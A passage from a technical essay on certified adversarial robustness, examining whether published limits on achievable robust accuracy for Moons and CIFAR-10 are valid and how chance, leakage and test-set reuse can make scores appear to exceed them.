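| Gaussian, means ±1.5 | 2 | 38.2% | 50% |

The last row is the easiest to check, because giving every input the same answer already achieves 50%.

The formula's limit does not exceed the true limit in any of these cases, and on Moons it cannot. Let h be the classifier that gives each location its most probable class after the first blur. If every location has positive density, as on Moons, then under equation 27 a blurred point counts as a success exactly when h gives the point's label throughout the perturbation set around it. The formula's limit is therefore the robust accuracy of h on the blurred distribution.

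Each blurred point is an original point x plus a random movement v. Saying that h is right everywhere around x + v is the same as saying that a copy of h, shifted by v, is right everywhere around x. The formula's limit is thus the average robust accuracy of many shifted copies of h on the original distribution. At least one copy must be as good as the average, so **the best achievable robust accuracy is at least as high as equation 27's figure.**

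The 85.72% for Moons is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable robust accuracy, not an upper bound. Together with the valid limit from the blurred Bayes error, it puts the best achievable robust accuracy on Moons between 85.72% and 90.76%, assuming that Zhang and Sun's numerical integration is accurate. Their network's certified accuracy of 84.24% is below this range, so the experiment didn't reveal the problem.

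The 67.49% for CIFAR-10 is even less certain. It comes from a kernel density estimate in 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in an image. Wheat and colleagues needed 2,500 points per class for a usable estimate of the Bayes error in four dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class. If the kernels are Gaussian, 67.49% is a lower bound on the best robust accuracy for the estimated distribution, which may differ greatly from the distribution of real photographs. Zhang and Sun instead used soft labels to estimate the Bayes errors of their image data sets at 3.1% to 5.2%. Their ordinary and robust limits for images therefore come from two different models of the same data.

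### The exact optimum from pairing points

Another approach calculates the best achievable robust accuracy directly. If two inputs from different classes are no more than 2r apart, their perturbation sets share at least one point, such as the midpoint. Any label the classifier assigns to that point is wrong for at least one of the two inputs, so the classifier can't be robust at both.

A lower bound on the robust error comes from pairing as many inputs of one class as possible with inputs of the other class that lie within 2r of them, using each input at most once. Any classifier fails on at least one input in each pair. If the classes are equally common and a share M of each can be paired, the robust error is therefore at least M/2. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) and Pydi and Jog (2020) showed that the best classifier achieves this bound. Finding the best pairing is a problem of optimal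 transport, a branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

For the uniform classes 0.22 apart, no pair is within 0.2, so M is zero and the best robust accuracy is 100%. For the two Gaussian classes with a radius of 0.3, M is 23.0% and the lowest robust error is half of that, 11.5%, the same as before. At a radius of zero, only inputs at the same location can be paired, and M/2 is the ordinary Bayes error.

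A computer can also find the best pairing for a finite data set, but the result tends to be too optimistic because it applies to the best classifier for those particular points, chosen with full knowledge of their labels. At a radius of zero, for example, two measured inputs with many decimal places are almost never identical, so the robust error for the data set is zero even if the classes overlap heavily.

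### Are real classes separated?

Perfect robust accuracy would be possible if inputs of different classes were never within 2r of each other. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image data sets meet this condition, because the distances they measured between images of different classes in standard benchmarks were larger than twice the usual radii. On this view, networks have low robust accuracy because of how people train them, not because of the data.

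Zhang and Sun reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some images could belong to more than one class. They point to CIFAR-10H, where people disagreed about more than a third of the images. CIFAR-10 gives each image only one label, so measuring distances between its images can't reveal this overlap.

The reply shows that the Bayes error is probably above zero, but it doesn't explain a robust limit as low as 67%. One dissenting answer out of about 50 is enough to put an image in that third, and if each image in it had only one, the estimated Bayes error would be only 0.7%. An ambiguous image also lowers the best achievable accuracy by the same amount at every radius. The radius matters only if small changes turn an image that clearly shows one class into one that could show another. A change of 2/255 in each colour value is barely visible. If people's answers seldom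 change under such perturbations, a classifier that labelled images as people do would have a robust accuracy close to its ordinary accuracy.

The measured separation is also weak evidence, because it is a minimum over a finite sample. Adding images creates new pairs and removes none, so the smallest distance between classes can only fall or stay the same. In a space with many dimensions, it can stay large even after an extremely large number of images have been added, even if the classes are not separated at all.

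Suppose 60,000 images are pure noise, with each of their 3,072 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides each label. No classifier can be right more than half the time on new images. Two of these images are within 0.9 of each other in the L-infinity norm only if all 3,072 values differ by 0.9 or less, which has a probability of 0.99^3,072, or about 4 in 100 trillion. Among the 1.8 billion pairs of images, the expected number this close is 0.00007. The two classes would therefore appear to be at least 0.9 apart, more than 50 times the distance of 4/255 that matters at a radius of 2/255.

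The example shows that the smallest distance between points of different classes can be large even when the classes overlap as much as possible. It doesn't show that classes of photographs overlap, because photographs are far more alike than noise. In two dimensions the smallest distance is more informative because it shrinks quickly as the sample grows, roughly in proportion to 1/n where the classes overlap. A large enough sample from Moons would contain points of different classes at almost the same position.

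The smallest distance also has the opposite weakness, since one mislabelled duplicate can reduce it to zero. A measure based on shares of the distribution is less fragile. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that allows exceptions. If each class has a region that contains all but a share δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of each class lies within 2r of another class's region, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. The paper gives formulas for δ and γ when each class is Gaussian.

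The guaranteed error can be well above the lowest possible error. For the Gaussian classes with means of ±1.5 and a radius of 0.3, regions extending 1.5 on each side of the means give δ = 13.4% and γ = 18.4%. The theorem then guarantees that a classifier exists with a robust error of at most 31.8%, while the lowest possible is 11.5%. Applying the theorem to photographs also requires an estimate of their distribution, which here comes from the internal representations of a pretrained network.

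## Comparing a settled score with the best achievable one

A score that has settled after thousands of test points measures only one classifier. The difference between that score and the calculated best achievable score may come from the classifier's own shortfall, from chance, or from an error in the calculated limit.

### More test data and more training data

Adding test points brings the test score closer to the classifier's population score. It doesn't change the classifier, so the gap between the population score and the best achievable score stays the same. If the Moons network has a population accuracy of 91.23%, ten million test points will give a score of about 91.23%, not the best achievable 91.46%.

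More training data produce a different classifier, which may be closer to the best one. Take the two Gaussian classes with means of −1.5 and 1.5 and standard deviations of 1. The best classifier switches its answer at zero and has an accuracy of 93.32%. A simple training method puts the switch halfway between the averages of the two classes' training points. With m training points per class, the position of the switch varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(2m), and the mean population accuracy is

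Φ(1.5/√(1 + 1/(2m))).

| Training points per class | Mean population accuracy | Gap to the best (percentage points) | Test points for a 95% margin equal to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.37% | 0.95 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 93.22% | 0.097 | 258,000 |
| 500 | 93.31% | 0.0097 | 25 million |

Ten times as much training data makes the gap about ten times smaller, and measuring the smaller gap takes about a hundred times as many test points.

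More training data closes the gap here because the method can represent the best classifier. A method that could only draw a straight boundary could not follow the interlocking arcs of Moons, so extra data would lead it to the best straight line and the rest of the gap would remain. The training objective can also leave a gap. Certified training lowered the Moons network's accuracy by 1.57 points because it also penalises fragile predictions, and more data might not recover those points.

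Published scores can plateau because of a limit in the method, well below the limit set by the data. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, Melis and colleagues list six training methods for ReLU networks, with certified accuracies between 35.25% and 35.84%. SortNet, a network designed so that its output can't change faster than its input, reaches 40.39% on the same benchmark. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

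### What the gap consists of

The difference between a calculated limit and a certified test score is the sum of four parts:

limit − test score = (limit − best achievable robust accuracy)
\+ (best achievable robust accuracy − classifier's robust accuracy)
\+ (classifier's robust accuracy − its certified population score)
\+ (certified population score − test score).

The measured gap combines the error in the calculated limit, the classifier's shortfall, its unproved robustness and the chance error. The shortfall and the unproved robustness can't be negative. The two errors can have either sign, so they can hide a real gap or create a false one. Ordinary accuracy requires no proof of robustness, so the unproved part is zero.

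Each part has a different remedy. A better classifier reduces the shortfall, a stronger verifier reduces the unproved robustness, and more test points reduce the chance error. Correcting the limit does not change the classifier.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy as a probability over the whole distribution and certified robust accuracy as a fraction of test samples, and calls the second a lower bound on the first. The bound holds when both are measured on the same test set or both over the population. But chance error, which is easy to overlook, can make a certified score from a small test set higher than the classifier's robust accuracy in the population.

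On Moons, the certified accuracy of 84.24% is 1.48 points below the calculated 85.72%. Zhang and Sun give no attack-measured accuracy, so nobody can tell how much of this gap is shortfall and how much is unproved robustness. The best achievable robust accuracy is also uncertain, between 85.72% and 90.76%. Ignoring chance variation, the shortfall and the unproved robustness together make up between 1.48 and 6.52 points.

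Attacking the same images helps to show how much of a network's robustness may be unproved. Melis and colleagues' network, AD-CERT, has a certified accuracy of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, and AutoAttack finds no error on 68.39% of the images, so at most 3.31 points of robustness are unproved. De Palma's teacher network is at the other extreme, and its low certified score is almost no guide to how far its robustness falls short.

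### How often chance puts a score above the limit

The probability that a test score exceeds a valid limit is the sum of the binomial probabilities of every number of passes that would put the score above the limit. The table treats the two settled Moons scores as population scores and Zhang and Sun's figures as the limits.

| Test points | Certified score above 85.72% (population score 84.24%) | Accuracy above 91.46% (population score 91.23%) |
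|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 63% |
| 100 | 38% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.002% | 20% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.5% |

The two columns differ because the certified score is further below its limit than the accuracy is. With 10,000 points, the certified score would have to be four standard errors too high to pass its limit, while the accuracy would have to be less than one standard error too high. It is therefore not surprising if a very good classifier scores slightly above the best achievable accuracy, even on a test set of the usual size.

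Shrinking the 95% margin to the size of the gap takes about 2,300 test points for the certified score and 58,000 for the accuracy. Even then, the interval would include the limit about half the time. Getting an 80% chance that the interval lies entirely below the limit takes about 4,500 and 117,000 points, respectively.

A looser limit is harder to exceed by chance. If the limit on the certified score is 90.76%, a network with a population score of 84.24% exceeds it on 3.6% of 100-point tests and almost no 1,000-point tests.

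### Reading a settled score

The estimated limit often has its own margin of error. If that error is random and independent of the test, the margin on the gap between the score and the limit is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Suppose a network scores 90% on 2,000 test points, with a margin of 1.3 points, and the estimated limit is 91.5%, with a margin of 1 point. The gap is then 1.5 points with a margin of about 1.65, so the network could already be at the limit.

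This formula doesn't work for a systematic error, such as a density estimate that always blurs the classes together. In that case it's better to work out the lowest and highest values the best achievable score could have. The lowest value shows how much improvement is certainly possible, and any score above the highest is impossible.

1. Calculate the 95% interval for the test score.
2. Write down the lowest and highest possible values of the best achievable score.
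3. If the whole interval is below the lowest value, a better classifier exists. The distance between them is the least improvement in population score that it would bring.
4. If the interval overlaps the range between the two values, the score is level with the limit as far as anyone can tell. More test points help if the interval is the wider of the two, and a better calculation of the limit helps if the range is.
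5. If the whole interval is above the highest value, something is wrong with the test, the comparison or the limit.

Step 3 may not hold for certified accuracy. The better classifier has a higher robust accuracy, but a verifier might not be able to prove it.

On Moons, the result for certified robust accuracy depends on the test size, which Zhang and Sun don't report. With 1,000 points, the certified interval runs from 81.8% to 86.3% and overlaps the range from 85.72% to 90.76%, so the score is level with its limit. With 10,000 points, the interval runs from 83.5% to 84.9%, which is below that range, so an improvement of at least 0.8 points is possible. Accuracy is level with its own limit at both sizes.

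Zhang and Sun take the small certified gap on Moons as a sign of "limited room for improvement" and the larger gaps on the other data sets as opportunities. The first conclusion holds only if the ceiling is close to the score, but the only valid ceiling, 90.76%, leaves room for up to about six and a half points.

### When the score is above the limit

To check whether chance could explain a score above the limit, a developer can calculate the probability that a classifier exactly at the limit would score at least that high. The probability is lower for any worse classifier. For a limit of 85.72% and a score of 88% on 1,000 points, it is about 2%. If the 88% is the best result from twenty networks, each tested on its own set of points, the probability rises to about a third.

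Leaked data are test points, or near copies of them, that were also in the training set. A network can memorise their labels, including labels that nobody could have predicted. If it passes every leaked point and has a population score of p, the share of leaked points that lifts the expected score to a limit L is

(L − p)/(1 − p).

A leak of only 2.6% of the test set into the training data would raise the Moons accuracy from 91.23% to 91.46%, while raising the certified score to 85.72% would take a leak of 9.4%. Removing every test point with a close match in the training data and recalculating the score shows whether leakage matters.

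Reusing test points can inflate a score even if the network never trains on them, because its developers try several settings and keep the one with the best test score. Suppose K networks are equally good and each pair disagrees on a share D of n shared test points. The difference between two scores then has a variance of D/n, so the chance error specific to each score has a standard deviation of √(D/(2n)). The largest of K such errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for K = 10 and 2.5 for K = 100. The table shows the resulting bias for D = 8%.

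| Test points | Best of 10 networks | Best of 100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +3.1 points | +5.0 points |
| 1,000 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| 10,000 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

Melis and colleagues provide a mild example. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they compared four teachers, whose students had certified accuracies of 35.21%, 35.60%, 35.61% and 35.84%. They chose the teacher whose student scored highest, and 35.84% is also their main result for this benchmark. That is 0.27 points above the average of the four, and selection alone would produce a gap of about 0.2 points if the networks disagreed on 8% of images. They also used certified accuracy to guide the tuning of their main training setting, but don't specify which images they calculated it on. They say they tuned little because complete verification takes a lot of computation, so the bias is probably small, but it is still comparable to the 0.48-point gap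 between AD-CERT and its closest competitor at 2/255.

They note that certifying on the benchmark's validation images is common practice. Many groups have therefore compared methods on the same images for years, and even a team that runs a single test builds on methods that were selected partly by their scores on those images.

Testing on new, independent points checks for chance, leakage and reuse at the same time. If the classifier's score then drops below the limit, one of the three probably explains the old score. On Moons this check takes almost no effort. For a network like AD-CERT at 2/255, somebody would have to collect and label new photographs before running certification, which took about 73 hours.

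If the score stays above the limit on fresh points, the test distribution may be easier than the one used to calculate the limit. For the two Gaussian classes, reducing the standard deviation of the test points from 1 to 0.9 raises the accuracy of the same classifier from 93.3% to 95.2%. Both numbers are correct, but the 93.3% limit doesn't apply to the new points. Taking the first points in a file can also produce an easier test set, as with De Palma's first 500 TinyImageNet images.

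A valid score can also exceed a valid limit if the two measure different things. The score may use a smaller radius, a different norm or a different source of labels. It may also be an accuracy measured with an attack, while the limit applies to robust accuracy, or it may depend on a "certificate" that relies on an estimate instead of a proof.

The remaining possibility is that the limit itself is wrong. The formula for Moons is known, so it makes sense to check the other explanations first. For photographs, the limit depends on an estimate of the whole image distribution, so it is reasonable to doubt it from the start.

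### Certified scores on CIFAR-10 against 67.49%

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, slow growth that Zhang and Sun consider consistent with their limit of 67.49% at a radius of 2/255. AD-CERT's 65.08%, from June 2026, is the highest certified score for a ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. Progress has slowed from about 1.5 points a year to less than one. A slowdown would be expected near a limit, but scores at 8/255 also levelled off, and SortNet was nearly five points above that plateau.

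If Melis and colleagues used the usual 10,000 images, AD-CERT's interval runs from 64.1% to 66.0%. Taken at face value, 67.49% is five standard errors above the score, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Attack-measured scores are much closer to the limit, or above it:

| CIFAR-10 network, radius 2/255 | Attack-measured | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| AD-CERT's teacher | 72.41% | none of the first 10 images |
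| De Palma's teacher | 73.26% | 1.2% of the first 500 images |
| Student trained without a certified loss | 73.62% | not reported |

Melis and colleagues trained the last network only to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, after removing the certified part of the training objective.

The attack-measured scores don't refute the 67.49% limit, because a stronger attack could bring any of them below it. For the network at 73.62% to be within the limit, AutoAttack would have to have missed errors on at least 613 (8.3%) of the 7,362 images that the network still classified correctly under attack.

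Attacks seem to miss fewer errors than the limit requires, at least on networks where verifiers can resolve all or nearly all images. On AD-CERT, the attack and the verifier leave at most 331 of 6,839 surviving images (4.8%) unresolved, and some of those are probably robust. The CIFAR-10 network of Maleki and colleagues had no unresolved images among 200. But both networks are unusually easy to verify, and attacks may miss more errors on networks without certified training. The scores of 72% to 74% give good reason to doubt the limit but don't disprove it.

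AD-CERT's robust accuracy on the test images is between 65.08% and 68.39%, so it could itself exceed 67.49%. That would require at least 242 of the 331 unresolved images to be robust. Even then, the result would only be a test score, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing offers a more direct test, because its certificates count as proofs apart from a small, controlled failure rate. Its radii are in the L2 norm, so they need converting. A corner of the L-infinity perturbation set differs from the original image by 2/255 in all 3,072 colour values, which puts it at a straight-line distance of

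√3,072 × 2/255 = 0.435.

An L2 certificate with a radius of at least 0.435 therefore covers the whole set. A certificate with a radius of 0.25 doesn't, so scores at that radius can exceed 67.49% without contradiction.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained smoothed classifiers on adversarial examples. Their best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 81% at a radius of 0.25 and 63% at 0.5. Linear interpolation gives about 68% at 0.435, which is too close to 67.49% to show which is higher, even if the scores came from all 10,000 test images. The 81% and 63% may also belong to different classifiers, since they list the best one at each radius.

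Diffusion classifiers have gone further. A diffusion model is trained to generate images by removing noise. To classify an image, the method adds noise to it and has the model remove the noise once for each class, as if the image belonged to that class. It then chooses the class that gives the best reconstruction. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, first derived a certificate from a limit on how fast this classifier's output can change. The certified radius can never exceed 0.39, so certified accuracy at 0.435 would be zero for any network. They then adapted the classifier to noisy images so they could use randomized smoothing.

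The smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 82.2% at a radius of 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5. The score at 0.5 is above 67.49%, even though that radius is larger than the comparison needs. Chen and colleagues used no training data beyond CIFAR-10, so extra data cannot explain the result.

But they tested only 512 images. The 70.7% score corresponds to 362 of them, and its Wilson interval runs from 66.6% to 74.5%, which includes the limit of 67.49%. If the images were a random sample, a classifier with a population score of exactly 67.49% would score at least 70.7% about 7% of the time. By the reading procedure, the score is level with the limit.

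The count at a radius of 0.435 would probably change that. The whole interval lies above 67.49% if at least 367 of the 512 images are certified, only five more than the 362 certified at 0.5. At 0.25, 421 are certified. If both scores come from the same smoothed classifier and the radii of the 59 images lost between 0.25 and 0.5 are evenly spread, about 15 of those images are still certified at 0.435, for a score of roughly 73.6%. Smoothing calculates a radius for every image, so anyone with the original results could check this by recounting, without running the model again.

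Emmanouilidis and colleagues report a higher score, 78.2% at an L2 radius of 0.5, but it doesn't belong in this comparison because it relies on an unproven estimate. Their method requires the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast a pretrained network's output can change near each image. They estimate it with CLEVER, a sampling method that doesn't rule out faster change elsewhere. Brau and colleagues explain the basic formula, in which the certified radius is the margin between the two highest class scores divided by a multiple of this constant. If the true constant were 25% higher than the estimate, a claimed radius of 0.5 would shrink to 0.4, which is too small to cover the perturbation set.

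The evidence from Chen and colleagues makes it likely that some classifier's certified accuracy already exceeds 67.49%. This wouldn't be surprising, because 67.49% is only a lower limit on the best robust accuracy, and it applies to an estimated distribution. If the population score is 70.7% at a radius of 0.5, a random sample of about 1,640 images would have an 80% chance of giving an interval entirely above 67.49%. If the score is 73.6% at a radius of 0.435, 445 images would be enough, which is fewer than Chen and colleagues have already certified.

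### CIFAR-10 accuracy against the Bayes error

Ordinary accuracy has already passed the limit that Zhang and Sun's figures imply. They put the Bayes errors of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 at 3.1% to 5.2% without saying which value is for which data set. They also say that the robust error is at least six times the Bayes error on both data sets, which fits their numbers only if 5.2% is the Bayes error of CIFAR-10. The best achievable accuracy on CIFAR-10 would then be 94.8%.

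*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses two CIFAR-10 classifiers with higher accuracies. A Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone reaches 95.2%, and a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, reaches 97.9%.

Chance could explain the first result, since a classifier with a population accuracy of 94.8% would score at least 95.2% on 10,000 test images about 4% of the time. Chance can't easily explain the Vision Transformer's result, which is 14 standard errors above the limit and would still be nearly six above if the Bayes error were 3.1%. Leakage can't easily explain it either, since about 60% of the test images would have to be in the training data to raise accuracy from 94.8% to 97.9%.

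Pretraining raises the question of which distribution to use when calculating the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun write that the distribution must include any additional training data. This is sensible when estimating a distribution from training data, but it doesn't justify a score above the limit, because the Bayes error of the test distribution limits every classifier, however it was trained.

A mismatch between labels is a more likely explanation. Zhang and Sun used the soft-label method of Ishida and colleagues, while the networks are scored against the benchmark's original labels. Ishida and colleagues had already traced a similar result on CIFAR-10 to this mismatch. A Bayes error of 5.2% may be right for annotators who see only a tiny, blurred image but far too high for the benchmark's labels.

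For those original labels, the Vision Transformer gives a better limit. Its error on 10,000 images is 2.1%, and the upper end of the 95% interval is 2.4%. The Bayes error is therefore at most about 2.4%, less than half of 5.2%, unless leakage or reuse has made the measured error too low.
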